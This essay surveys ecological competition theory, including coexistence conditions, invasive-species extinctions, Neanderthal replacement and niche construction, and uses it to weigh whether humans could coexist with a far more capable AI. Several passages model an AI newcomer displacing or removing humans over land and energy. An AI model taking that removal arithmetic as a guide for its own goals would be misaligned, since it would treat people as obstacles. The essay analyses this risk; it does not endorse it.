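Plants and algae can't swap one food for another in this way. Tilman distinguishes *substitutable* resources, such as two kinds of seed, from *essential* ones, such as phosphate and nitrate. An alga needs both phosphate and nitrate, and its growth depends on whichever is in shorter supply.

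Diatoms need phosphate, as well as silicate for their shells. Tilman ran 76 long competition experiments between two freshwater diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, with the two nutrients in different proportions. He predicted the outcomes from measurements of how each species grew on each nutrient. *Asterionella* dominated when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* dominated when silicate limited both. At proportions in between, the two coexisted because *Asterionella* was short of silicate while *Cyclotella* was short of phosphate. Sommer (1983), in *Algal Nutrient Competition in Continuous Culture*, notes that Tilman offered this as an answer to Hutchinson's puzzle that didn't depend on changing conditions in the lake. The same growth model explained almost 75 per cent of the variation in the two species' relative abundance along a natural gradient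 of these nutrients in Lake Michigan.

The proportions of the resources affect the outcome of competition, even if a larger total supply doesn't save the loser. Researchers have tested this prediction extensively in controlled experiments with bacteria, plankton and land plants (Brauer, Stomp and Huisman, 2012). In Chesson's terms, according to *Linking modern coexistence theory and contemporary niche theory* (2017), changing the proportions alters the competitors' relative advantage, while changing what each of them uses up alters their overlap.

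Extra resources can therefore destroy coexistence. If someone adds silicate to a tank where both diatoms live, silicate no longer limits the growth of *Asterionella*. Both species are then short of phosphate, and *Cyclotella* loses. Similarly, an AI gaining access to practically unlimited energy wouldn't necessarily make things easier for humans. If energy had been limiting the AI, both sides could then end up short of something else, such as land.

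### How many species can share a few resources?

A lake can hold tens of species, far more than the two diatoms living on two nutrients. As a general rule, species living together at steady numbers can't outnumber their *limiting factors*. These include scarce resources, predators, hiding places and anything else that both affects a population's growth and depends on how many individuals there are.

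The reason is an extension of the R* argument. Each species' break-even condition gives one equation for the levels of the limiting factors. Two species on one resource give two equations for one unknown, three species on two resources give three equations for two unknowns, and so on. Ecologists used to say that such equations were infinitely unlikely to have a common solution. *Competitive Exclusion* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1980) adds that even if a solution exists by coincidence, it can't be a balance that the populations return to after every small disturbance.

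The limit is only a maximum, so ten limiting factors don't guarantee that ten species will survive. The species may overlap too much or be too unequal.

Hutchinson looked for other factors that might let competing algae coexist in a lake. Some algae need vitamins that others make in excess, so a less efficient species could survive by releasing a vitamin that its stronger competitor needs. A predator that eats one competitor and spares the other could also keep both going. Chesson explains how this might happen when the predator attacks the stronger species, which then has to eat more to replace its losses. This reduces its advantage without changing what either species lives on. Hutchinson also suspected that many lake algae live mainly on the bottom near the shore, where there is more variety, and spend only part of their time in open water. He thought that this might explain much of the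 puzzle in lakes, but not in the open ocean, and he doubted that vitamins and predators could account for tens of species. His main answer was that the plankton never reaches a steady state.

### Variation over time

Hutchinson compared the time one species needs to displace another with the time the environment takes to change. Bacteria in a steady laboratory culture finish competing long before conditions change. Birds and mammals compete so slowly that the seasons repeat many times before one species wins, so each competitor has to cope with the whole range of conditions. Algae have generations of days or weeks, so the season may change while they are still partway through competing.

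The stronger competitor can change with conditions. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* describes experiments in which the diatoms *Asterionella* and *Synedra ulna* competed at temperatures between 8 and 24 °C. *Asterionella* displaced *Synedra* below 20 °C, and the reverse happened above it. A lake whose temperature crosses 20 °C during the year would favour each of them in turn.

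Some disturbances do not delay competitive exclusion, although many ecologists long thought that any disturbance would. Barabás and colleagues show this with a model of two species that compete for nest sites. Let F be the fraction of sites that are empty. Each species grows at a rate bF − m, where b is its birth rate and m its death rate. Suppose both have the same b, while m is 0.2 for the first species and 0.3 for the second. The first species' growth rate is then 0.1 higher, whatever F is. A storm that empties half the nests raises both growth rates equally, so the second species keeps losing ground at the same pace. If the birth rates differ, the arithmetic is a little longer, but F still cancels out.

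Variation helps competitors coexist only if they respond to it differently and each gains more from it when rare. In the lottery model, Chesson's example, young animals or seedlings compete for the spaces that adults leave when they die. Different years suit the young of different species, and adults live long enough to survive several bad years. A rare species loses little in a bad year, but in a good year it can take many of the vacant spaces because few of the young competing for them are its own. Ecologists call this the *storage effect*. According to Barabás and colleagues, researchers who measured it in ten forests found it one and a half times as strong in the tropics as in the far north, although they compared the trees only in pairs.

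Armstrong and McGehee found that competitors can create the variation themselves. They modelled two predators that eat the same prey in a constant environment. Predator 1 breaks even at 100 prey and predator 2 at 110, so by the R* rule predator 1 should win. But predator 1 has a limited appetite, and when it lives alone with the prey, their numbers cycle between glut and famine. It gains little from the gluts and suffers in the famines, so it needs more prey on average than it would if prey numbers were steady. With the numbers Armstrong and McGehee chose, that average is above 110, and predator 2, which makes full use of the gluts, can move in. If predator 2 becomes common, the cycles die down towards a steady 110 prey, which is enough for predator 1 to grow. Both persist, and later work extended the result to any number of predators on one kind of prey.

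This is an exception to the limit on the number of species, but it depends on the resource being alive. Prey breed, so they can overshoot and crash. Armstrong and McGehee also considered a single non-living resource, such as space or a chemical nutrient, which becomes available again as soon as its user dies. The R* rule holds in that case, whatever the shape of the growth curves, as long as more of the resource always means faster growth. Most of the resources in the argument about AI are non-living. But Armstrong and McGehee showed that any number of species can coexist on four or more such resources, because competition for them can set off cycles too.

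### Separation in space

Competitors that live in different places can coexist even if one grows more slowly on average. Barabás and colleagues show that a species' growth over a whole landscape is its average growth across all places, plus a term for how concentrated its members are where they grow best.

Suppose a plant increases by 20 per cent a year on a rocky hillside and shrinks by 40 per cent a year in the valley, where a stronger competitor shades it. If the plants were spread evenly between the two, the species would shrink by 10 per cent a year. If nine tenths of them were on the hillside, it would grow by 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40, or 14 per cent a year.

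The plant survives on the rocky hillside because its stronger competitor grows less well there than in the valley. A place is a refuge only while something limits the stronger competitor's expansion into it, such as poor soil or the difficulty of getting there.

Some field measurements may underestimate coexistence because they don't capture variation across space and time. When researchers measured competition between annual plants on serpentine soil in California, they found that most pairs shouldn't be able to coexist. Barabás and colleagues point out that the measurements came from a single place and time, so they would have missed any coexistence that depends on varying conditions.

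### Being similar doesn't make coexistence safe

Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007), in *A niche for neutrality*, argued that two species almost equal in fitness can meet Chesson's condition with only a weak tendency to limit themselves more than each other. Very similar competitors are still not bound to coexist, because a small difference in their way of life is enough only if it makes each limit itself more than the other.

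Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, show what is wrong with that inference. Overlap and advantage are not two dials that can be turned separately, because the same traits usually affect both. Start with two identical species and change one of them by a small amount δ (delta), say in the length of its beak. The advantage moves away from 1 roughly in proportion to δ. The overlap was at its maximum to begin with, and near a maximum a curve is almost flat, so the overlap falls only in proportion to δ². Writing p and q for the two constants of proportion, the condition for coexistence becomes

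pδ < qδ², or δ > p/q

If p is 0.1 and q is 1, the difference between the species, δ, has to be more than 0.1 for both to survive. When δ is 0.01, one species has an advantage of 0.1 per cent, but the overlap falls by only 0.01 per cent, so the weaker species dies out. When δ is 0.2, the advantage is 2 per cent and the overlap falls by 4 per cent, so both survive. Two competitors have to differ by some minimum amount to coexist, unless they are exactly equal, in which case neither recovers when rare. Barabás and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a similar argument.

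A species can reduce competition by changing its diet, but it may still die out if its new food is too scarce. Song and colleagues give formulas for a range of resources in which the middle is the most plentiful, such as seeds of different sizes. Suppose one species specialises in the most common size and its rival shifts its diet towards larger seeds, by one standard deviation of the range of sizes it eats. This reduces the overlap to 0.78, so both species can survive if neither has an advantage above 1.28. If the supply of seeds is spread over twice as wide a range as the diet, the species that didn't shift has an advantage of about 1.11, and both survive. If the supply is spread over only half as wide a range, the advantage is about 1.49, and the rival dies out.

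Checking competitors in pairs isn't enough when there are more than two. Barabás and colleagues give an example of three species that each limit themselves more than they limit either of the others, with no difference in advantage, yet none of them can recover when rare. Part of the reason is that the effects of several competitors add up. Suppose two strong species have alphas of 0.1 on each other and 1 on themselves, so that together they level off at about 0.91 each. A third species loses 60 per cent of its growth rate for every unit of either one. Against only one of them, which would level off at 1, the third species would keep 40 per cent of its growth rate and could recover when rare. Against both, it loses 0.6 × 1.82, or about 109 per cent, and dies out.

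## How often has competition driven species extinct?

In a glass tube, competition for food can eliminate a species in about two weeks. Outdoors, the closest equivalent to Gause's experiment occurs when people bring a species to a new region, by accident or on purpose. The new species arrives among residents that already use the local food, light or space, and biologists can see which species remain. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, count more than 37,000 alien species established outside their natural range, about 3,500 of which have documented harmful effects.

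### Causes of recorded extinctions

Ecologists once disagreed about whether alien species had caused many extinctions. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, searched the Red List, the main international database of threatened and extinct species. It listed alien species as a cause for fewer than 2 per cent of the 762 species that had died out through human activity.

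Clavero and García-Berthou, in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*, replied that the search had missed most of the evidence. The database had a searchable field for causes, but its compilers had filled it in for only 39 of the 762 species. It was blank for all 129 extinct birds, even where a note elsewhere in the entry explained the extinction. The robust white-eye of Lord Howe Island, for example, was common until black rats arrived. Clavero and García-Berthou went through the entries one by one and found causes for 170 extinct animals. Alien species had contributed to 91 of those extinctions and were the only cause given for 34.

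*Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions* (Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi, 2019) covers 935 plant and animal species that have died out since 1500 or survive only in captivity. Non-native species contributed to 300 of these losses and were the only listed cause of 126.

But "alien species" includes rats, cats and diseases as well as competitors. Introduced predators were responsible for four-fifths of all documented vertebrate extinctions linked to invasive species, according to an analysis by Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported in The New York Times (2008). One predatory snail, the rosy wolfsnail, may have eliminated at least 134 other snail species after people released it across the South Pacific to control a pest. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, concluded that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with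 habitat loss and interactions such as predation. The more recent review *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* also rates alien predators as far more dangerous than alien competitors.

The difference is less clear among threatened species, most of which are not yet extinct. Gurevitch and Padilla counted the following threats in the Red List.

| Threat | Plant species affected | Animal species affected |
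|---|---|---|
| Competition from alien species | 100 | 37 |
| Alien species eating them | 48 | 113 |
| Livestock | 521 | 92 |

Habitat loss affected 6,069 species, far more than all of these together. Competition looks like the larger danger to plants if we compare only the first two rows, but it is hard to tell whether an alien plant pushed out a native one or moved in after something else had killed it. Of the threatened plants that alien species affect in the United States, only 4 per cent faced alien plants alone, without pigs, goats, cattle or direct habitat damage as well. Gurevitch and Padilla suggest that an alien species might be the last of several causes of an extinction, or might play no part in it.

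Sax explained the difference between predators and competitors by saying, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor's advantage usually varies from place to place, so the weaker species is more likely to have somewhere left to live.

The extinction of Steller's sea cow, a huge marine mammal that grazed on kelp, is one of the few that look like exploitation competition. People hunted the sea otters that ate sea urchins, and the urchins multiplied and ate most of the kelp. Hunters also killed sea cows, so even here competition was probably not the only cause.

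These records may understate the effects of competition. Almost half of the 935 entries that Blackburn and colleagues studied list no cause. Five centuries may also be too short for a slightly better competitor to drive a slightly worse one extinct. A species can lose many of its populations without appearing in a count of global extinctions (Ricciardi 2004). When people turn a forest into farmland, conservationists record the result as habitat loss, though one could also call it competition for land.

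Even allowing for this, Moravec's claim that species almost never survive superior competitors is hard to support, because there are few documented cases of competition alone causing a global extinction.

The record suggests that newly arrived species are more dangerous than native ones. Blackburn and colleagues found native species implicated in only 28 of the 935 extinctions, and never as the only cause. They suspect that most of the alien species harmed residents that had not evolved alongside anything similar. This would help explain why, according to Roy and colleagues, 90 per cent of the extinctions attributed mainly to invasive species happened on islands. An advanced AI would also be a newcomer, so island birds are probably a better comparison for humans than grasses that have long shared a meadow.

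### How strongly species limit themselves

Many competing species survive together, in theory because each limits itself more than it limits its rival. In *Competition and coexistence in plant communities*, Adler, Smull and colleagues (2018) screened more than 5,400 publications and found 39 plant studies that had estimated both effects. In 67 per cent of the species pairs, plants harmed both their own kind and the other species, but on average they harmed their own kind four to five times as strongly. In nearly all the remaining pairs, plants competed with their own kind but helped the other species.

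If each of two species limits itself four times as much as it limits the other, their niche overlap is 0.25, and they can coexist even if one has nearly a fourfold advantage. But plants that grow together today are the ones that haven't yet excluded each other. Researchers are less likely to have measured pairs in which one species eliminated the other, so the average probably understates how strongly two species would compete if they met for the first time.

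Other pooled results are weaker. Kinlock (2019) reanalysed experiments on 31 plant communities and found that competition within species was only sometimes more intense than competition between them. *Competitive ability underpins the effect of spatial aggregation on plant performance* pools experiments that compared plants growing in clumps of their own species with plants mixed at random. If plants suffer most from their own species, they should do worse in clumps. On average they did about 12 per cent better, a difference that could be due to chance, and individual species varied in both directions. The researchers think their result may differ from that of Adler, Smull and colleagues partly because they gave less weight to less reliable observations.

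### Is exclusion the right thing to expect?

In *Moving beyond the “Diversity Paradox”*, Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022) examined the 100 most cited recent ecology papers on diversity and coexistence and found that 30 opened by presenting diversity as an unsolved puzzle. Diversity is puzzling only if one expects competitors to eliminate each other, and Simha and colleagues argue that ecologists expect this because of their models rather than what they observe in nature.

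They also surveyed studies that had tested particular pairs of species for stable coexistence. On average, 41 per cent of the pairs in a study met the criteria, and the most common result for a study was that no pairs did. Yet many of these species were living side by side in nature at the time. Either many natural communities are on their way to losing species, or the tests miss some of what lets species coexist, and both could easily be true. A short experiment in one place leaves out good years, refuges and the other species in the community.

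This can be consistent with the finding that plant species limit their own growth four or five times as much as they limit each other's, though the two seem to clash. That finding is an average over many pairs of species, which can include pairs in which one species is a much weaker competitor.

Simha and colleagues trace the expectation of exclusion to an assumption that gains are zero-sum. In the R* model, a bacterium eaten by one *Paramecium* is unavailable to any other. In the usual form of the Lotka–Volterra equations, other species can only reduce a species' growth. A researcher who assumes that resources are few and scarce and that neighbours can only do harm is bound to find that coexistence needs a special explanation. Simha and colleagues connect these assumptions to the economist Thomas Malthus, whose essay on population influenced Darwin, and to Hardin's habit of justifying his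 principle with examples from markets.

The criticism is partly right. Models of this kind leave out helpful neighbours, which Adler, Smull and colleagues found in close to a third of the pairs they examined. But the models don't assume a zero-sum outcome, which is only a special case of the Lotka–Volterra equations. Even if the idea has dubious origins in Malthus and markets, it can still be true.

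There is also a good case for keeping exclusion as a baseline, because a simple model that predicts the wrong outcome can show researchers what to look for, as it did for Hutchinson with plankton. Simha and colleagues accept that this approach has been fruitful and agree that two species with identical requirements can't coexist. But they compare the exclusion principle to a baseline in genetics, the theory that natural selection doesn't affect most genetic variation, which some geneticists want to abandon because it so often fails to fit the data. They propose replacing the exclusion principle with a "coexistence principle", under which it is unsurprising that many species survive together and researchers have to explain exclusion instead.

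The choice of baseline matters less to people worried about AI than to an ecologist planning an experiment. A baseline is a starting point for research, and neither one gives the probability that two particular competitors will coexist.

### The Neanderthals

These snails and grasses could not plan ahead or invent better tools. The closest known case of one intelligent species replacing another is the disappearance of the Neanderthals from Europe and western Asia about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Both species hunted large animals in the same landscapes, so their niches probably overlapped a good deal.

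*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds culture, meaning skills and tools, to the Lotka–Volterra equations. In the model, a larger population sustains more culture, and more culture allows the land to support a larger population. A small group of modern humans could displace a larger group of Neanderthals if it started with enough of a cultural lead, even if the two species were equally intelligent. *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) simulates both species spreading across a map as the climate changed. The simulation produced a realistic Neanderthal extinction only if modern humans were much better at exploiting scarce food.

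In both models, though, the advantage is an assumption. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) instead gave Neanderthals and modern humans equal abilities and let modern humans keep arriving from Africa. Local groups of both species occasionally died out by chance, but only modern humans had replacements arriving from elsewhere, so they eventually took over.

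Vaesen and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, modelled Neanderthal populations without modern humans. They found that the populations were so small that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and chance variation in births and deaths could have been enough to end them. Other researchers blame diseases that modern humans brought, or the climate.

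The Neanderthals also didn't vanish completely. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have roughly 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA because Neanderthals and modern humans interbred, and Hardin's principle applies only to populations that don't interbreed. Archaeologists have found little evidence of fighting between the two groups.

Competition probably contributed to the disappearance, given the timing and the overlap in what the two species ate. But this is a single, poorly understood case. Models with very different causes can all produce the same outcome, so we can't conclude from the disappearance alone that the more capable species won because it was more capable.

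### Does coexistence in nature make coexistence with AI likely?

Some people argue that humans and a powerful AI will probably help, avoid or ignore each other, because creatures with different goals so often do. Humans are far more powerful than bees, jellyfish and plankton, for example, yet we look after bees because they pollinate our crops, swim away from jellyfish, and rarely think about plankton.

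Extinctions caused by competition are hard to count because we see only the species that survived. If the weaker species died out in 400 of 1,000 past encounters with a stronger one, someone who surveyed the pairs alive today would find only the other 600, all coexisting, and might conclude that coexistence is practically guaranteed.

Introduced species are better evidence, because biologists often know which species lived in an area before they arrived. This evidence is still fairly encouraging: fewer than a tenth of established introduced species have documented harmful effects, although nobody has studied all of them closely. When resident species died out, competition was seldom the main cause.

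But a typical introduced plant isn't vastly more capable than the plants it competes with. Humans are the obvious example of a species with that large an advantage. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports that the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens counted 912 extinctions over the past 500 years in data covering almost 2 million species. That is about one in 2,000, which seems low for species facing a much more capable competitor.

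I doubt that it is much comfort, for two reasons. Most of those species are insects and other small creatures whose needs hardly overlap with ours, and many could disappear without anyone noticing. Survival is also a low standard. A species with a few hundred members left in a nature reserve counts as coexisting with humans, but few people would be happy to see humanity reduced to that.

In a more careful version of the argument, AI may be far more capable than humans, but this doesn't change the odds. Greater capability would make it easier to get rid of humans, but also easier to avoid them or work with them.

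This leaves out the land that a newcomer gives up by working around a resident. Suppose the newcomer would lose 100 in effort by removing the resident or 10 by working around it, and the resident's land is worth 50 to the newcomer. The newcomer then loses 60 in total by working around the resident, so avoidance is the better choice. If the newcomer were ten times as capable, it would lose 10 in effort by removing the resident or 1 by working around it. The land would still be worth 50, so avoidance would lose it 51 in total, and removal would be the better choice.

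If the land were worth only 5, the newcomer would still avoid the resident, at a cost of 6 instead of 10. Greater capability therefore needn't lead to disaster, but it does change the odds. Chesson's condition similarly requires less overlap as the advantage grows. Plankton are fairly safe from our indifference because they occupy very little that we want, but forest animals are less safe because they live on land that could grow soya.

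## What changes when a competitor reshapes its environment?

When people clear a forest to grow soya, they harm the monkeys by removing the trees that bear their fruit, not by competing with them for it. The R* rule can't represent this, because in that model a species harms its rivals only by using up something they both need. It also leaves out species that make their own habitat, as beavers do when they make ponds.

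*Niche construction* means changing the environment in ways that benefit whoever changes it. When a consumer multiplies, it makes its own food scarcer, which slows its growth and can leave room for a rival. A niche builder may instead make its food more plentiful or its home safer as it multiplies, so it can keep growing past the point where it would otherwise have stopped.

Biologists disagree about how much the term "niche construction" should cover. *Niche Construction Theory* (Odling-Smee, Erwin and colleagues, 2013) includes feeding and changes that harm the species making them. Nearly every organism qualifies under that definition, and *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) accepts that researchers have to judge which changes are large enough to matter. The narrower sense, which covers only improvements, is more useful for working out who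 survives a competition because it separates building from eating. A beaver's dam counts in either sense, and it can outlast the beavers that built it, so later generations inherit the pond.

### Two consumers, one resource and one predator

Kylafis and Loreau (2011), in *Niche construction in the light of niche theory*, added building to an existing model of competition. Two species, A and B, eat the same resource, and the same predator eats both of them. Each species grows, per head, at the rate

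faR − mP − d

where R is the amount of resource left uneaten and P is the number of predators. The first term is births, which depend on how fast the species feeds (f) and how well it turns food into offspring (a). The second is deaths from predators, which attack at a rate m, and d is the death rate from everything else. The resource renews itself at the rate k(S − R), where S is the level it would reach if nobody ate it. The predators multiply whenever they catch enough to more than replace their own losses.

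For example, suppose the two growth rates are

A: R − P − 1

B: R − 0.5P − 2

Without predators, species A could live on a resource level of 1 while species B would need 2, so A would drive B out. But predators catch A twice as easily as B. Both species hold steady only when the resource level R is 3 and the predator level P is 2, which we find by setting both growth rates to zero. At those levels, A is limited mainly by predators and B mainly by food.

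Suppose also that when R is 3, the resource renews fast enough to feed 14 consumers, and that the predators hold steady when there are 10 of species A to hunt, with each B counting as half an A. Then

A + B = 14 and A + 0.5B = 10

so there are 6 of A and 8 of B. If the resource could feed fewer than 10 consumers, B would starve. If it could feed more than 20, the extra food would end up supporting so many predators that A would die out. Between those limits they coexist, because each species adds more to its own main problem than to its rival's.

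### Four ways to build

Kylafis and Loreau then let A improve its position in one of four ways. It can renew the resource, as some plants do when they enrich the soil with nitrogen from the air. It can hinder its rival's feeding, as *Sphagnum* mosses do by creating cold, airless bogs where other plants grow badly. It can reduce predation on itself, as some plants do by feeding and sheltering ants that protect them from herbivores. Or it can increase predation on its rival, as some corals do by sheltering crabs that remove competing seaweed.

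The numbers in the table continue the example above, and A has a modest effect in each case. When A renews the resource, each A adds enough to feed a fifth of a consumer. In the other cases, A changes the relevant rate by a fifth. The last two columns give Kylafis and Loreau's general results.

| What the builder does | Number of A | Number of B | Room for coexistence if A builds | Room for coexistence if B builds |
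|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 8 | – | – |
| Renews the resource | 5 | 10 | wider | narrower |
| Hinders the rival's feeding | 3.3 | 13.3 | narrower | wider |
| Reduces predation on itself | 10 | 4 | narrower | wider |
| Raises predation on the rival | 4 | 10 | narrower | wider |

When A renews the resource, B benefits more than A does, because B is the one short of food. The additional B then support more predators, which leaves A slightly worse off than if it had not renewed the resource. B could now survive even if the natural supply fed only 8 consumers instead of 10.

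If A instead protects itself from predators, its main problem, it multiplies and eats more of the food that B is short of. B then needs a food supply that could feed more than 12.5 consumers, where 10 used to be enough.

Both ways of hindering B seem to backfire on A because the table includes only the effects that pass through the food and the predators, as Kylafis and Loreau's analysis did at first. At this stage of the calculation, the hindered B eat a fifth less but breed as fast as before. The food they leave supports more B, which feed more predators, which catch more A. Kylafis and Loreau knew of no earlier report of such a case.

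Their main result is that improving the environment helps a rival only when it eases the factor that limits the rival more than it limits the builder. A large improvement can therefore harm a rival, while a small one can help it. In nature, anemonefish help a rival this way. They live among the tentacles of sea anemones, and their presence creates more places for them to live. They can't defend all the new places, so a competing damselfish moves in and the two species coexist.

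### What the builder keeps for itself

The model next adds the benefit that only the builder gets. A nitrogen-fixing plant, for instance, uses much of the nitrogen itself before the rest leaks into the soil.

Suppose A renews the resource as before but also gets 10 per cent more growth from its food, so that its growth rate becomes 1.1R − P − 1. The levels at which both species hold steady rise to 3.33 for the resource and 2.67 for the predators. More food is left uneaten, but there are also more predators, which A can now withstand better. A's numbers rise to 6.8 and B's fall to 6.3, below the 8 B would have had if A had never renewed the resource. When A gained no extra growth, its renewal raised B from 8 to 10. Renewal starts to harm B once A's extra growth passes about 5.5 per cent.

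The private benefit also changes the odd result about hindering. If B eats a fifth less and also grows a fifth less from what it eats, it can't survive in this example. Kylafis and Loreau find that in all four cases, a builder with a net private benefit can live in a wider range of conditions, at its rival's expense. They compare hindering to interference competition, because the builder directly harms its rival.

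*Myrica faya*, a nitrogen-fixing tree that people introduced to Hawaii, seems to fit this pattern. It increased the nitrogen available in the soil of native forests, but the extra nitrogen mainly supported its own growth.

Building doesn't always benefit the builder. The mounds of red wood ants are warm, humid and full of organic matter, which suits both the ants and microbes, some of which may make the ants ill. The model is also simple, with one resource and one predator, and Kylafis and Loreau warn against drawing general conclusions from it about communities with many of each.

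### Why open improvements die out

*Diversity, dilemmas, and monopolies of niche construction* (Krakauer, Page and Erwin, 2009) describes a problem for a population that builds habitat but keeps none of it for itself. In the model, as summarised in *Expansion, Exploitation and Extinction* (Wetherington and Keymer, 2020), a population spends a fraction c of its effort on building and the remaining 1 − c on reproducing. If it is alone, it does best when c is about a half. With much less building, there is too little habitat, and with much more, there are too few offspring to fill it.

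If a second population joins the first but puts only 10% of its effort into building, and both can use everything that either builds, the second spends 90% of its effort on reproducing while the first spends 50%. The second population replaces the first, even though the first built nearly all of the habitat. Once the first population is gone, the habitat it maintained disappears too.

Yeast can show the same pattern. To live on sucrose, yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks the sugar down outside the cell, where any neighbour can absorb the products. In well-mixed laboratory cultures, "cheater" strains that don't make the enzyme can displace the "cooperators" that do. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* proves that if all the usable food in a vessel depends on an enzyme of this kind, even a few cheaters will cause both types to die out. The ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls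 until too few cooperators remain to process the food.

Organisms that improve their environment should persist only if they can keep much of the benefit. Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *Pleiotropy allows the evolutionary maintenance of positive niche construction* gives the examples of social spiders, whose offspring take over the web, and burrowing animals, which occupy a burrow as soon as they have dug it. In *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction*, Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2022) modelled organisms that put effort into making their surroundings more predictable so that they have less to remember. Because everyone nearby gains from predictable surroundings, the strategy lasts only if those who make the effort can monopolise the gains, for example by hiding food.

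### What monopoly does to rivals

Wetherington and Keymer's simulation places builders and exploiters on a 256-by-256 grid of sites, each occupied, vacant or destroyed. Sites are destroyed at random. Both kinds can colonise vacant sites, but only builders can repair destroyed ones. Exploiters colonise faster because they do no repairs.

When builders could repair sites anywhere on the grid, the exploiters took over, the builders died out, and eventually every site was destroyed. When they could repair only the sites next to them, builders were usually first to reach the new habitat, which gave them a partial monopoly. Three outcomes were then possible, depending on how quickly sites were destroyed.

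With moderate destruction, both kinds survived, as exploiters chased clusters of builders around the grid. Together they filled fewer sites than builders would have filled alone. With rapid destruction, the exploiters became stranded in pockets, unable to reach repaired sites, and died out. The builders then did as well as they would have without a rival. With slow destruction, exploiters could surround the builders and cut them off from sites to repair, and everything collapsed as before.

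Monopoly therefore allows the builder to survive but doesn't guarantee that it will, and it can be fatal to a rival that has come to depend on what the builder makes. Neither side attacks the other in this model. The exploiters disappear only because the old habitat decays and they can't reach the new one.

### Competition and help in one theory

Ecologists have mostly studied competition and help with separate theories, which is a problem if a small private benefit can turn one into the other. Koffel, Daufresne and Klausmeier (2021), in *From competition to facilitation and mutualism*, extended niche theory to cover both. They treat organisms as interacting mainly through their effects on one or two features of the environment. For example, a plant that depletes the soil's phosphorus and enriches its nitrogen could compete with a neighbour short of phosphorus but help one short of nitrogen.

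Two new ideas follow from this. *Niche facilitation* occurs when one species widens the conditions in which another can invade or persist. The *Allee niche* is the set of conditions in which a species can persist once it is common but can't grow from low numbers. A nitrogen-fixing plant on very poor soil could be in this position if a dense stand would enrich the soil enough to support itself but a few plants wouldn't. The usual test, which checks whether a species can recover when rare, would then wrongly suggest that the plant can't persist there. Koffel, Klausmeier and Daufresne (2018), in *A contemporary niche theory of positive interactions*, add that a second species sometimes makes it easier for the first to invade without changing the conditions in which the first can persist.

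Distance can also determine whether neighbours compete or help each other. In *Diffusion of constructed resources and specialism promote facilitation in spatial systems*, Ardichvili, Barot and colleagues modelled plants that both use up nutrients and add to them. In their model, when nutrients spread between patches, two neighbours expected to compete can instead help each other.

In some cases, dominance may alternate between competitors. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026) describes two species that each use up their own resource while producing the other's. The dominant species depletes its own resource and builds up the other's, until the other species becomes dominant. In this model, both species can survive in the long run only if dominance keeps alternating.

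### Humans

Farming is a form of niche construction in which a consumer looks after its own food. Humans do it, and so do some ants, beetles and fish. *From apparent competition to facilitation, impacts of consumer niche construction* models a consumer that eats two foods and cultivates one of them. If cultivation has few drawbacks for the consumer, the consumer and its crop both become more abundant and the other food declines. If the drawbacks are larger, such as less time for foraging, the uncultivated food can increase.

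Humans are much closer to the first case, and they use land and energy for far more than food. People stop eating when they are full, but no such limit applies to heating, transport or concrete. A human body at rest needs about 80 watts. *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) reports that total energy use in 2014 averaged about 3,600 watts per person across countries and reached 26,000 in Qatar, about 325 times the resting rate.

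Humans now use much of the world's plant growth. Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2013 that harvesting and land-use change together took up 25 per cent of the growth that natural vegetation on land could have produced in 2005, up from 13 per cent in 1910. According to *Circling the drain*, the total mass of land vegetation has fallen by about half since farming began.

The mass of animals, by contrast, has grown. *Circling the drain* estimates that vertebrates, excluding birds, amphibians and some sea mammals, weighed about 300 million tonnes in total 11,000 years ago, nearly all of it wild. By 2015 the total was 1,850 million tonnes, of which 76 per cent was domestic animals, 23 per cent people and 1 per cent wildlife. The figures for the distant past are rough, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners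 have largely ignored how uncertain such estimates are.

Present-day estimates are better but still differ. The data in *Mathematical statistics of wild mammal biomass* (2026) cover 4,795 species of wild land mammals, which together weigh about 22 million tonnes. *The Anthropocene by the Numbers* (2021) reports that livestock outweigh wild land mammals and birds by about 30 to 1, which implies about half as much livestock as *Circling the drain* does. On either estimate, wild animals make up at most a few per cent of the total.

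People increased the total mass several times over, but wild animals still lost most of theirs. This was far from zero-sum, since people and livestock gained much more than wildlife lost, but almost all of the increase went to people and the species they chose to look after. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle and 25 billion poultry. White-tailed deer and wild boar, which both live readily around farmland, have the largest total mass of any wild land mammals and together make up about a fifth of the mass of all wild land mammals. The least abundant half of the species make up 0.23 per cent of it.

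### Most losers weren't after the same food

People eat little of what a forest beetle or an orangutan eats. The same seems to be true of most species that have declined because of humans, though the evidence is indirect. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* attributes the worldwide decline in biodiversity mainly to changes in land use, and notes that livestock alone occupy more than a quarter of the land surface. This agrees with Gurevitch and Padilla's count of the Red List, in which habitat loss threatened far more species than alien competitors did.

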